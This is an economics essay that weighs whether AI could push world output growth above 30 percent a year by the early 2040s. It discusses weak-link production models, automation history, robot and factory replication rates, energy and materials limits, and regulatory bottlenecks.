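Explosive growth in AI capability need not cause explosive growth in output. Ord points out that many models describe a growing number of AI workers with human-level ability, rather than rising intelligence. METR mentions that AI might improve mainly at research and development, leaving most other work unchanged. Chan and colleagues add that even superhuman AI may have to wait for physical experiments, new supply chains and regulators.

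Faster research could raise output by improving technology in every industry. For output to grow by 30 percent in a year with ordinary growth in capital and labour, total factor productivity (TFP) would have to rise by 28 percent. With an r of 0.32, cumulative research would have to grow to 2.2 times its previous level that year. It ordinarily grows by about 3 percent a year, enough to raise TFP by 1 percent. AI would therefore have to do about 37 times as much research as the world now does in a year, and companies would have to apply the results almost immediately.

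That would take the equivalent of about 370 million researchers, if there are now ten million. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, OpenAI's chips alone could support about 20 million AI researchers at today's running costs, within a range of 2 million to 200 million. A few doublings of that number would be enough, so applying the results within a year looks harder than supplying the researchers.

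AI workers could also raise output directly. Suppose labour receives 60 percent of income, AI performs 5 percent of production tasks, and other capital and technology stay the same. With no weak links, multiplying the number of AI workers by 1,000 would raise output by only 23 percent. A 30 percent rise would require about 6,300 times as many.

But if AI performed a quarter of production tasks, the AI workforce would have to grow only about sixfold in a year. Davidson and co-authors report in World Commerce Review that the world's stock of AI computing power has doubled every seven months since 2022, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. The efficiency of AI software is also rising about 2.5-fold a year, so the number of AI workers the world could run is already growing about eightfold a year. On these assumptions, output could grow by 30 percent in a year without any intelligence explosion. This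 again assumes no weak links. If σ were well below 1, extra AI workers in the same quarter of tasks would soon add almost nothing to output.

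## The case that tasks AI cannot do would limit growth

Many economists expect weak links, the tasks that stay slow or costly, to keep growth moderate even if AI becomes extremely capable. Jones and Tonetti have worked out this argument in the most detail. Their idea of weak links goes back to a 1993 theory by Michael Kremer. He drew partly on the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made a few rubber seals brittle, a failure that better engines or computers would not have prevented.

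Computers are the main historical example. A desktop computer today has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but Jones points out that its user is not 100 million times as productive. The share of American business income that goes to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. If computing could easily replace other inputs, companies would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper.

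### Making part of the economy infinitely productive

Suppose AI could do a group of tasks in unlimited amounts at no cost, and the amount of every other task stayed the same. If the group now accounts for a share s of GDP, output rises by the factor

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The result follows from the production function that Jones and Tonetti use,

Y^(−k) = sum over all tasks of a × y^(−k), where k = (1 − σ) / σ.

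Here y is the amount of one task and a is its weight. Each task's fraction of the sum equals its share of costs. When a task becomes unlimited, y^(−k) falls to zero, so the sum shrinks to 1 − s times its old value. Solving for Y gives the factor above.

| Tasks that become unlimited | Share of GDP (s) | Rise in output, σ = 0.3 | Rise in output, σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% |
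| All cognitive work | 33% | 19% | 50% |

Cognitive work here means anything a person could do remotely with a computer. Jones and Tonetti assume that it accounts for half of all labour income, and labour income is about two thirds of GDP.

With s at one third, the jump exceeds 30 percent if σ is above 0.39. If AI took over all cognitive work within a single year, Barnett would win if σ were 0.5 and lose if it were 0.3. Ordinary growth of 3 percent that year would lower the threshold only to about 0.37. The threshold depends more on how fast the change happens. The table shows how high σ must be for growth to exceed 30 percent a year when the gain is spread evenly over several years.

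| Years until AI does all cognitive work | σ needed if s is one third | σ needed if s is one half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.43 |
| 5 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

According to an earlier version of the paper, quoted in MBI Deep Dives' *The Slow Singularity*, a 50 percent gain over a decade would add around 5 percentage points to yearly growth. Growth would then be extraordinarily fast, but still far below 30 percent a year.

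The last column uses a larger share because Jones has since raised it. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports that, in the published version of Jones's essay, cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and replacing it raises GDP by 19 percent. The formula gives the same result if σ is 0.2. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that a later version of Jones and Tonetti's paper uses this value. The effects of the larger share and the lower σ happen to cancel out.

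### Workers who move to the remaining tasks

The calculation holds constant the amount of work that AI does not take over, as if the accountants and programmers it replaced went on to produce nothing. If they became nurses, builders and electricians, they would increase output in the tasks that limit growth.

Suppose all of them moved, they were as productive as the people already in those jobs, and the capital stock stayed the same. With cognitive work at half of labour income, labour in the remaining tasks would double. Output would then rise by 48 percent with σ at 0.3 and by 100 percent with σ at 0.5. The σ needed for a 30 percent jump would fall from 0.39 to about 0.2. Erdil and Besiroglu's formula for a one-off jump also assumes that capital moves, so it gives even larger gains.

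Half the workforce could not retrain in a year, and Korinek and colleagues model this delay. In their extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Growth still reaches 15 percent that year, even though the model leaves out robots and most of the feedback from automated research. Growth can therefore be very fast despite weak links if automation is fast enough.

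The static calculation also ignores investment. Higher output would pay for more machines in the remaining tasks, and AI researchers might find ways to automate some of them. But AI needs chips and electricity, so its output cannot be unlimited or free. Over a decade or more, the omissions probably make the formula's estimate of the gains too low. Within a single year they matter less, because retraining, investment and research all take time.

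### Evidence on substitution between tasks

Economists have few direct estimates of σ. Jones and Tonetti infer it from the elasticity between capital and labour as a whole. When machines become cheaper, companies use more of them in tasks that machines already do and also give them new tasks. The measured elasticity includes both responses, so it should be higher than σ. Gechert and colleagues' review of many studies suggests that the measured elasticity averages 0.3. More recently, Young estimated it at 0.4 to 0.5, and Oberfield and Raval estimated it at 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti therefore regard 0.3 as a reasonable value for σ.

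Korinek and colleagues, including Jones, use 0.5, a value estimated across three broad groups of occupations. They note that other estimates range from below 1 to above 1. *GATE*'s default is about 0.6. At that value, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by almost 90 percent, even if nobody changed jobs.

The threshold of 0.39 lies in the middle of these values, so the evidence does not settle whether output would grow by more than 30 percent in a year if AI suddenly took over cognitive work. All the estimates also come from fairly small changes in prices and wages. If half of all work became almost free, companies would have strong reasons to redesign their products and methods to use less of whatever remained expensive. That would make σ higher in the long run than these estimates, though probably not within a year.

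### Seventy years of automation

Jones and Tonetti base their forecasts on an estimate of how much automation contributed to past growth. In their model, a company gives a task to machines at the point where machines become as cheap as workers. Since the costs are equal at that moment, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, because machines keep getting better at the task and people hardly do. Growth of total factor productivity (TFP) is then

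improvement of people and other sources + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people).

Official statistics do not measure how fast machines and people improve at individual tasks. To separate the two rates, Jones and Tonetti assume that newly automated tasks previously used, on average, at least as much labour as the tasks that people keep. They defend this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as long calculations, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. Tasks that people find hard take them many hours, so automating those tasks frees a lot of labour.

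Workers freed by automation move to the remaining tasks, which raises labour productivity by at least x / (1 − σ) a year, where x is the share of the remaining human tasks that companies automate each year. In American private business since 1950, x has been about 1.7 percent, so if σ is 0.3, this effect adds at least 2.4 percentage points a year. But labour productivity, adjusted for labour's changing share of income, grew by only 2.3 percent a year, so all other sources, including improvements in the workers themselves, contributed at most −0.1 points. Better machines must therefore account for all of the 1.2 percent annual growth in total factor productivity. Because capital received 35 percent of income, machines must have improved at least 3.6 points a year faster than people.

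Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if companies had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but machines had kept improving at the old ones. At least 87 percent of TFP growth would have disappeared. Improving machines at a fixed set of tasks soon adds little, because people still do the other tasks at about the same speed.

Jones and Tonetti got the value of x from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which searches for sources and writes reports. They had it list about 150 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far companies had automated each one by a given date. By its estimates, the automated share of tasks in private business rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. The January 2026 version of the paper called these estimates the key "weak link" in the results.

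The historical conclusion depends much more on ChatGPT's figures than on the disputed elasticity, σ. In the March version's tests, halving ChatGPT's automation rate reduces the minimum gap between machines and people from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, while lowering σ to 0.1 reduces it only to 2.2.

### Growth in the simulations

For their forecasts, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Automation raises output, some of the output pays for research, and new ideas improve machines, which then take over more tasks. At the pace seen in private business since 1950, growth reaches 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent higher than it would be with constant growth.

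This slow path looks almost the same for 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always keep 3 percent of them. So whether full automation is possible has almost no effect on its forecast for 2042.

In the faster simulation, based on the computer industry, machines improve 9.5 points a year faster than people. Jones presented updated results in May 2026 under the label "Moore's Law everywhere", named after the trend toward denser computer chips. The figures for 2042 and for the year in which growth passes 30 percent come from a hyperbola through the growth rates for 2030 and 2040, and are not in either source.

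| Faster simulation | 2030 | 2040 | 2042 | Growth passes 30 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 version | 6.1% | 9.6% | about 11% | around 2052 |
| May 2026 version | 7.3% | 13.0% | about 15% | around 2047 |

The rates are for American income per person, and population growth in the model adds about one percentage point to total growth. Even with that point added, the economy is growing at only about half the required pace when the bets end. The simulation reaches 30 percent annual growth five to ten years too late for Barnett to win the bets.

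Jones and Tonetti's projected dates for explosive growth have moved earlier as they have revised their work. In February they described explosive growth as coming after a 75-year delay, according to Balsinde's (2026) summary of their talk, in *Past Automation and Future AI*. The change comes largely from adding the computer-industry case, not from new evidence about the economy. That case is already too fast in one respect, since it starts with growth of more than 4 percent per person in 2020 and implies more than 5 percent in 2026, when the IMF expects the whole American economy to grow by 2.3 percent.

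The model also shows how much automation a 30 percent year would require. If capital's share of income stays constant, income per person grows by about x / (1 − σ) a year, where x is the rate at which companies automate the remaining human tasks, plus the half a percent by which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve. With σ at 0.3, growth of 30 percent requires companies to automate about a sixth of those tasks within a year, roughly ten times the historical rate. With σ at 0.5, they would need to automate an eighth. So once workers have time to move, the speed of automation matters much more than the value of σ.

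### Acemoglu's estimate for the next decade

The economist Daron Acemoglu expects much less from AI than even the slower simulation. Jones and Tonetti report his 2024 estimate that AI will raise TFP growth by less than 0.1 percentage points a year over a decade. He uses Hulten's theorem, under which the productivity gain is approximately the cost saving on each task multiplied by that task's share of the economy.

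Korinek and colleagues illustrate the method with their middle scenario for 2030. AI affects 30 percent of work, companies use it for 40 percent of that work, and it lowers costs there by about 36 percent (0.45 on the method's logarithmic scale). Labour's share of income is 60 percent, so productivity rises by 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45, or about 3 percent.

Small changes in such inputs can change the estimate a lot. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's choices and arrived at 0.7 percentage points a year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) gives an estimate closer to Acemoglu's, with the effect peaking at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and GDP 1.5 percent higher by 2035.

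These figures are all far below 30 percent, but the method does not rule out a rise that large. If AI performed all the work that people now do at the same 36 percent saving, the sum would be 0.6 × 0.45, equivalent to a rise of about 31 percent, though the approximation is rough for changes this large. Acemoglu's figure is small because he expects AI to affect few tasks profitably within ten years. His figure is reasonable evidence about the early 2030s if AI remains a tool for limited purposes, but weak evidence about 2042 if AI's uses have broadened by then.

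### Whether research would remove the bottlenecks

Most replies to Jones and Tonetti accept that weak links exist but dispute how long they would last. Coey (2026) points out in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that new ideas in Jones and Tonetti's model improve all tasks according to a fixed pattern. In reality, the tasks that hold back production would become the most profitable to automate, so companies would direct their research at them.

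Coey also suggests adding digital workers, whose number grows with investment in AI. This would make less difference than it seems to, because capital in the model already grows with investment, and Jones and Tonetti show that finding a new way to do a task is equivalent to making a machine or worker more productive. More digital workers would remove a bottleneck only if they could do the tasks that still need people.

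A more basic objection is that AI may change the quantities that Jones and Tonetti estimate from the past. For example, they assume that ideas keep getting harder to find at the historical rate, but Coey thinks AI could make it easier to combine earlier discoveries and choose promising experiments. Their data on individual industries also end between 2017 and 2021, before AI agents did much work. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

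Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, reasoning much as Jones and Tonetti do but expecting capable robots sooner. Jones and Tonetti think people will keep some tasks for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class or calming a patient with dementia at night. Bayesian Investor expects robots to match a typical worker at general physical labour by about 2030. The remaining weak links would then be inputs such as energy, which investment can expand, and the elasticity of substitution (σ) between human and machine tasks would no longer matter much.

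### The debate between Clancy and Besiroglu

Matt Clancy and Tamay Besiroglu debated many of the same points in Asterisk in 2023. They defined explosive growth as growth of at least ten times the past century's average rate for at least a decade, which is a stricter test than a single year of fast growth.

Clancy used a simple model of research in which inventors have to complete every one of many tasks. If machines take over half of the tasks and the displaced researchers do nothing, progress is no faster, because the other half take as long as before. If the researchers retrain, each remaining task gets twice as many people and progress doubles. If machines take over 1 percent of tasks a year while every task becomes 1 percent harder, the two effects cancel and growth stays constant, much as it did in the twentieth century. Growth can become explosive only if automation speeds up greatly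 or reaches every task.

Besiroglu replied that partial automation could still raise output a great deal. He estimated that if machines could do 75 percent of tasks, a tenfold increase in digital workers might have the same effect as doubling the human workforce. If nobody changes jobs, the weak-link formula supports this estimate only when σ is above about one third. When σ is 0.3, even unlimited digital workers would raise output by only about 80 percent. If people and equipment also moved to the remaining quarter of tasks, output could rise about sevenfold. Besiroglu concluded that bottlenecks could prevent explosive growth only if AI were unable to do a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter or more, and automation took about a century.

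Clancy answered that machines had already taken over the tasks of dockworkers, assembly-line workers and human calculators, and that companies could have multiplied those machines without limit. The workers moved to other jobs and growth stayed at 2 percent. Companies also always had good reasons to automate whatever was most expensive, and they spent more and more on research, yet growth did not accelerate. This is a serious problem for the claim that directed research would quickly automate the tasks that limit growth.

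Besiroglu thought past automation was slow because engineers had to design a machine for each small part of production and reorganise everything around it. General-purpose AI could take over many tasks at once with fewer changes. The computing power used to train AI had been doubling every six months, so he expected automation to rise from 20 percent of tasks to 90 percent within a few decades. That is fast by historical standards, but the transition could easily last beyond 2043.

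Clancy expected "a billion little bottlenecks". Robots might lack dexterity, or an AI system might have to learn a trade as slowly as an apprentice because nobody had recorded the necessary data. Growing crops and running experiments would still take time. Audiences might keep paying for human performers, and regulators might delay new products. Some of the extra intelligence would go into contests between rival advertisers or political parties, which add little to output. Different obstacles would slow different industries, so no single one would have to stop growth. Where there were no obstacles, products would become very cheap and the industries that made them would shrink as a share of the economy, as farming has.

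Besiroglu thought researchers could shorten many of these delays. A company could launch dozens of rocket designs at once, instead of launching one, studying the explosion and building another a year later. AI could also plan more informative experiments and replace some of them with simulations. A shortage of a material would limit growth only if the material was vital, had no substitute and remained scarce despite a huge effort to produce more. Clancy considered most of these answers speculative, since each depended on abilities that AI might not have.

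Besiroglu also argued that long-lasting bottlenecks could make the eventual surge larger. While a few human tasks hold output down, machines keep improving at everything else, but much of that improvement has no visible effect until the last tasks are automated. Growth could then rise very suddenly. This makes a year of growth above 30 percent more plausible at some point, but the longer the bottlenecks last, the less likely that year is to come before 2043.

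## How fast factories, robots, chips and power supply could multiply

If AI could do every task, growth would depend on how quickly machines could build more machines, along with the factories and power stations they need. The world's capital stock now takes more than twenty years to double. Unless technology improved unusually fast, raising gross world product by 30 percent in one year would require the stock of equipment and the combined workforce of people and machines to each grow by about 29 percent that year.

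### Measured growth in 2025 and 2026

Some of the relevant industries already grow much faster than 30 percent a year, but they are small. The robot figures in the table are based on production trends for 2022 to 2025 that Denain and Rivière (2026) estimated in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* The growth figure for AI computing capacity comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, and the figure for its power use comes from The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. The figures for chip factories, electricity and primary energy are approximate.

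| | Growth per year | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid robots produced | 300% | 16,000 in 2025 |
| AI computing capacity | 200% | Over 10 gigawatts, about 0.3% of world electricity use |
| Four-legged robots produced | 130% | 81,000 in 2025 |
| Solar electricity | 30% | A little under a tenth of all electricity |
| Drones produced | 29% | 16 million in 2025 |
| Industrial robot arms produced | 9% | 570,000 in 2025 |
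| Capacity to make chips of all kinds | 7% | |
| All electricity | 3% | Average use of about 3,500 gigawatts |
| Primary energy | 1–2% | |

An industry adds to world growth in proportion to its size. An industry that triples in a year would have to start at 15 percent of world output to add 30 percentage points by itself. At $100,000 each, a year's production of robot arms is worth about $57 billion, or 0.05 percent of gross world product (GWP). Humanoid robots are the fastest-growing category, but they started from almost nothing, and Denain and Rivière note that buyers mostly want them for research or marketing because the robots can do little useful work.

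Growth in AI computing has already slowed. The capacity that companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Shipments of a single product can still grow very quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom shipped about 65 percent more TPUs, a type of AI chip, in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Chipmakers can achieve such growth partly by switching factory capacity from other chips to AI chips, but they will run out of capacity to switch as AI's share rises.

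Electricity supply is another limit. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Even if AI's total power use doubled only once a year from 10 gigawatts in January 2026, it would exceed the world's present electricity use in 2034. Solar power is the only large energy source growing at about the required 30 percent a year, and it cannot make total electricity supply grow faster than solar itself does. If solar kept up that pace while other generation stayed level, it would supply half of all electricity by about 2034, and total supply would then be growing by 15 percent a year.

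### How quickly an automated industry could copy itself

Present trends describe an economy in which people still do most of the work. Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimated how fast a fully automated one could grow in *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* (2026). He used American government tables that record what each of 398 industries buys from the others and how much equipment it owns. If people consume nothing and reinvest everything, the fastest growth that all industries can sustain together is the g that solves

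(I − A − D) x = g B x.

In this equation, x lists each industry's output, and I x equals that output. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the materials and parts it uses up, D gives the equipment it wears out, and B gives the equipment it must own. The left side is the output left for expansion, and the right side is the new equipment needed to grow at rate g. With only one industry, the equation becomes g = (1 − a − d) / b. If each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of materials, wears out 10 cents of equipment and requires owning 70 cents of equipment, then g is 0.4 / 0.7, or 0.57, and output doubles in 1.2 years.

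Each row of the table adds an assumption to the row above it.

| Assumption | g | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 1.1 years | 84% |
| Robots and computing have to be paid for | 0.56 | 1.2 years | 75% |
| Factories run at emergency capacity | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 120% |
| Mining gets costlier and construction takes time | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 80% |
| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 2.2 years | 38% |

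Every row is above 30 percent. The simple formula for growth under full automation lacked a value for output per unit of capital that comes from data, and this calculation partly supplies one. The result does not depend much on cheap robots. If robot bodies and computing cost ten times as much as Binder assumes, output still doubles in just over two years at current factory hours, before allowing for consumption.

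Binder holds technology fixed. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, he allows for cheaper, short-lived equipment and more labour-intensive production methods from earlier decades, and his central estimate of the doubling time falls to between four and eight months. In AI Frontiers, he writes that replacing fossil fuels with solar and nuclear power at today's costs would instead bring the doubling time closer to two years.

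He calculates growth in physical output, mostly machinery, metals and buildings, and does not convert it into GDP. Machines might become so cheap that a huge increase in their number would add little to the value of output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) gives the example of American farming, which became far more productive but shrank to less than 1 percent of GDP.

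A reader of Binder's first article objected that chip production could be the real limit, because it is extremely complex and new capacity takes a long time to build. Binder answered that chips make up a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so producers could start more plants to make up for long delays. He also conceded that his tables might not reveal a chip shortage because they group chips into a larger industry. The objection seems reasonable for a surge that begins soon, since a few specialised machines limit production of the most advanced chips, but it is weaker for one that begins in the late 2030s, after a decade of heavy investment.

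MacAskill and Moorhouse reach a similar result from building times. New power stations and high-tech factories take one to three years to build, not counting permits. In their example, automated factories can reproduce themselves in two years, and three quarters of them are used to make more factories. The stock then grows 1.75-fold every two years, or 32 percent a year. Growth would be 21 percent a year if reproduction took three years, and 75 percent if it took one. Normal building times therefore imply growth rates ranging from well below to well above what Barnett needs.

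### Learning curves and fruit flies

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an industrial explosion in three stages. In the first, AI tells human workers how to do physical jobs as well as the best workers do them now. They estimate in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) that this, together with a larger manual workforce, could raise physical output about tenfold. Spread over eight years, that gain would mean 33 percent growth a year without any robots. But ten times the output would also require far more materials and equipment, however skilled the workers were. One reader doubted that the manual workforce could double quickly, arguing that many office workers would rather be unemployed than do manual work.

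In the second stage, robots build robots. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that with plenty of AI labour and current physical technology, it could double in about a year. Robots would also get cheaper as companies gained experience. Davidson and Hadshar have no reliable data on this for robots, so they use data from other industries and expect the stock to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles.

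Suppose the doubling time halves after every three doublings, as in the economy as a whole. If the first three doublings take a year each, the next three take eighteen months in total and the three after that take nine months. If the doubling time starts at the observed six years, the first three doublings alone take eighteen years. Learning therefore matters much less before 2043 than the initial doubling time, which is the least certain number in the calculation.

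MacAskill and Moorhouse apply a similar learning curve to the price of a robot. Solar panels became about 20 percent cheaper with each doubling of total production. The world has made perhaps 100,000 humanoids, and the best models cost about $100,000. If humanoids followed the same curve, the price would fall to about $23,000 after ten million robots, which is close to what Binder assumes, and to about $2,500 after ten billion. It is a guess that robots will follow this curve, since solar panels are much simpler products with no moving parts.

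The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines build things. Davidson and Hadshar note that fruit fly populations can double within days and rat populations in about six weeks, so physics allows complex things to copy themselves quickly. Some readers thought even this too cautious, because engineers might improve on evolution. But a fly eats food that other organisms have already made, and it cannot smelt steel or generate electricity. The comparison is useful for estimating the eventual limits of technology, but not much use for predicting growth in the 2030s.

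### Why the first doubling would be slow

An economy cannot start growing at its maximum rate as soon as machines can do every job, because today's industries make mostly consumer goods and services, and few of the machine tools, metals and factories needed for rapid expansion. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder calculates the fastest route from the present American economy to an automated one. He treats energy production as the best single measure of the economy's size because everything needs energy and the energy industry is slow to expand.

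If all additional output goes into investment, factories run around the clock and new plants start work at once, machinery and metal production double within months, but energy production still takes more than two years. The table shows more realistic cases, with construction delays of half a year.

| Largest share of output reinvested | First doubling of energy | Second doubling | Average growth during the second |
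|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 years | 2.3 years | 35% |
| 30% | 5.3 years | 3.2 years | 24% |

During the first doubling, growth averages only 17 percent a year in the better case and 14 percent in the other. If GWP followed energy production in this model and half of output were reinvested, full automation would have to arrive by about 2036 for a surge to be under way in time, by the beginning of 2041. If 30 percent were reinvested, a little more than the world invests now, full automation would have to arrive by about 2032.

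These dates could be too strict, because companies will probably have built many more robots and data centres by the time AI can do every job, and better technology would shorten each doubling. They could also be too generous, because the model assumes a planner directs investment perfectly from the first day, using construction methods that robots would first have to learn. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That is fair, because the calculations assume full automation and don't estimate how likely it is.

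### Wartime production and the supply of robots

Wars provide the best evidence of how quickly factories can respond to sudden demand. Denain and Rivière estimate that American fighter plane production grew by a factor of 1.25 a year before the Second World War raised demand, and by a factor of 2.8 a year once it had. Synthetic rubber production grew by a factor of 4.65 a year, though building that industry from almost nothing took four years. In the most comparable cases, sudden demand multiplied the yearly growth factor by 1.4 to 2.2. An increase of this size would shorten the doubling time for drones and robot arms to 10–16 months.

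The war gives less reason to expect fast growth in total output. Governments converted car factories to make weapons, which meant that much of the increase in weapons came at the expense of other goods. The American economy never grew by more than 19 percent in a year during the war. But wartime factories needed human workers, who were in short supply by the end, and Denain and Rivière don't count any help robots might give in building more robots.

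They consider what would happen if robots became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. They think production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 is clearly achievable, and 5 to 10 million is plausible. The main shortage would be precision reducers, the gears between a robot's motors and joints. Current output would limit production to about 500,000 humanoids a year, but manufacturers could expand quickly because reducers don't need the extreme precision or clean rooms that chips do.

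Even 10 million robots would be few compared with a workforce of more than three billion. Binder assumes that a robot working day and night replaces about four people. Companies would therefore have to add about 220 million robots in a year to enlarge the workforce by 29 percent with robots alone. Starting from 10 million a year at the end of 2030, production would need to grow by about 32 percent a year to reach 220 million by the end of 2041. If useful robots arrived seven years later, production would have to more than double every year to meet the same deadline. The materials would be manageable, since a humanoid weighs about a tenth as much as a car, and 220 million humanoids would weigh less than a quarter as much as all the cars the world makes in a year.

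### Building times

Factories for robots are among the quickest things to build. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days and began trial production eight months after breaking ground. Denain and Rivière put the usual time at 10 to 12 months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although an existing car plant can be converted in 6 to 10 months.

Other parts of the economy take much longer to build. A chip plant usually takes two to four years, and a long power line often takes about ten. A new mine often takes more than fifteen years from discovery to first production. Builders would have to start a typical chip plant by about 2039 and a long power line by about 2032 for them to operate throughout 2042. Most new mines in use that year would be at deposits that geologists have already found.

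Such delays matter more when growth is fast. If the economy grows by 30 percent a year, a company that needs two years to build a power station has to plan for an economy 69 percent larger than today's. With a ten-year delay, it has to plan for one almost fourteen times as large. Few companies would risk building for that much growth before they could see it happening, so the slowest projects would probably start too late. In Binder's model, with half of output reinvested, lengthening the average delay from half a year to a year adds eighteen months to the first doubling.

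Robots could shorten construction by working through the night, and Binder thinks large factories might then take three to six months to build. But robots would not shorten the wait for permits. Caplan thinks permits alone make explosive growth implausible, because getting them can take a decade.

### Growth in output without growth in energy

Barnett's bet with Sanders also counts a 30 percent jump in primary energy use. Econbrowser's *Energy demand and GDP* (2014) shows, using data for 99 countries, that richer countries generally use more energy per person. If energy use rises by 0.7 percent for each 1 percent of extra income, roughly the pattern across countries, 30 percent more output requires about 20 percent more energy. Barnett could then win on GWP in a year when energy use rose by well under 30 percent.

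The world's energy use per unit of output has fallen by 1 to 2 percent a year. For output to rise by 30 percent while energy use rose by only 2 percent, energy use per unit of output would have to fall by 22 percent in one year. The Energy Transitions Commission, which studies how to reduce emissions, expects that electrification and better appliances could give people more travel, cooling and manufactured goods with less energy overall, according to AlCircle's *GDP and AL industry included, here's how the world could double prosperity*. But people replace cars, boilers and factories over decades.

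A surge in cognitive work could need much less energy than one in manufacturing. In Binder's central estimate, a server that draws about 12 kilowatts replaces some 130 workers, or about 90 watts per worker. A billion digital workers would then use less than 3 percent of the world's electricity. But this figure depends on an estimate of the brain's computing power, which has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If each digital worker needed a hundred times as much computing power, a billion of them would use more than twice the world's current electricity use.

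One reader of Davidson and Hadshar argued that a solar-powered factory cannot reproduce itself faster than its panels can generate the energy used to make them. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*, Binder estimates that this takes 1.6 years with present solar technology, including the energy used by suppliers. Such factories could not double in weeks, but they could still grow by up to 90 percent a year. At 30 percent growth, about two fifths of the power would go into building more capacity. Thin panels designed to last only a year could cut the 1.6 years to about ten days, but they would need solar cells that nobody yet makes on a large scale.

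### Land, oil and copper

Physical limits on the economy's total size are too distant to matter for one year's growth. Oil is the main resource that could run short. Binder calculates that building an economy four times the present size with current methods would largely exhaust oil reserves, although factories could switch to electricity, coal or gas.

The speed of mining is a more serious constraint than the amount in the ground. Nearly all the copper ever mined, about 800 million tonnes, is still in use in buildings, cables and machines. Increasing the world's equipment by 30 percent in a year would therefore take about 240 million tonnes of new copper if its composition stayed the same. Known reserves of 980 million tonnes would cover this, but mines now produce 23 million tonnes a year, less than a tenth of what would be needed.

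Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-sectional area of a copper one but weighs half as much, and the ore is plentiful. However, smelting aluminium takes about 15 megawatt-hours of electricity per tonne. Replacing all 240 million tonnes of copper with half that weight of aluminium would use about 1,800 terawatt-hours, or 6 percent of the electricity the world now generates in a year. Companies would also have to build more smelters first, because current smelters produce only about 70 million tonnes a year.

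## Regulation, adoption and the uneven spread of growth across countries

Builders who had enough copper, robots and electricity would still need permission to use them. Caplan bases his side of the bet mainly on this point. He lists bottlenecks in resources, distribution, technology and politics, and considers the political ones the hardest to overcome.

### Caplan's political bottlenecks

Caplan's example is nuclear power. Commercial reactors were running by the late 1950s, and their fuel is compact and releases no carbon dioxide in use. Few governments banned the technology, but licensing, lawsuits, local opposition and changing safety rules raised costs and slowed construction until companies in most Western countries stopped ordering reactors. Nuclear power's share of world electricity has fallen from a peak of about 17 percent in the 1990s to about 9 percent.

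The argument applies even if AI is very capable. An excellent design for a power station or a drug adds nothing to output until officials, courts, insurers and neighbours allow its use and someone delivers the results to customers. Officials usually lose little by refusing permission, but they take the blame if they grant it and something goes wrong. Better technology does not change these incentives, and each industry has its own set of approvals. Caplan also considers whether an AI could persuade regulators to give approval. He thinks there is a limit to how persuasive any being can be, and he points out that regulators could ask an AI how to resist.

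Caplan asks how gross world product (GWP) could more than double in a year when permits take a decade. The bet requires only 30 percent growth, so he is arguing against a much stronger claim. His example also fits construction better than office work, since a company could replace its accountants with AI by renting computing power in an existing data centre, without needing a building permit.

Under the weak-link formula, regulators could keep AI out of half the economy without ruling out a 30 percent year. If AI did unlimited work in the other half and nobody changed jobs, output would double with an elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) of 0.5, and rise by 35 percent with a σ of 0.3. Regulators might prevent a 30 percent year by slowing the change in the half open to AI, since a 35 percent gain spread evenly over two years is only about 16 percent a year.

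Governments can also act fast in an emergency. Germany opened a gas import terminal at Wilhelmshaven within ten months of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and regulators authorised the first Covid vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery. Erdil and Besiroglu think the huge gains from automation could similarly overcome regulation. The Foundation for American Innovation argues in *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) that this would mean violating property rights on a massive scale and replacing today's institutions, which could not cope with such rapid change. Erdil and Besiroglu cite China's growth of 10 to 15 percent a year as a precedent, but the foundation replies that China started from a much lower base.

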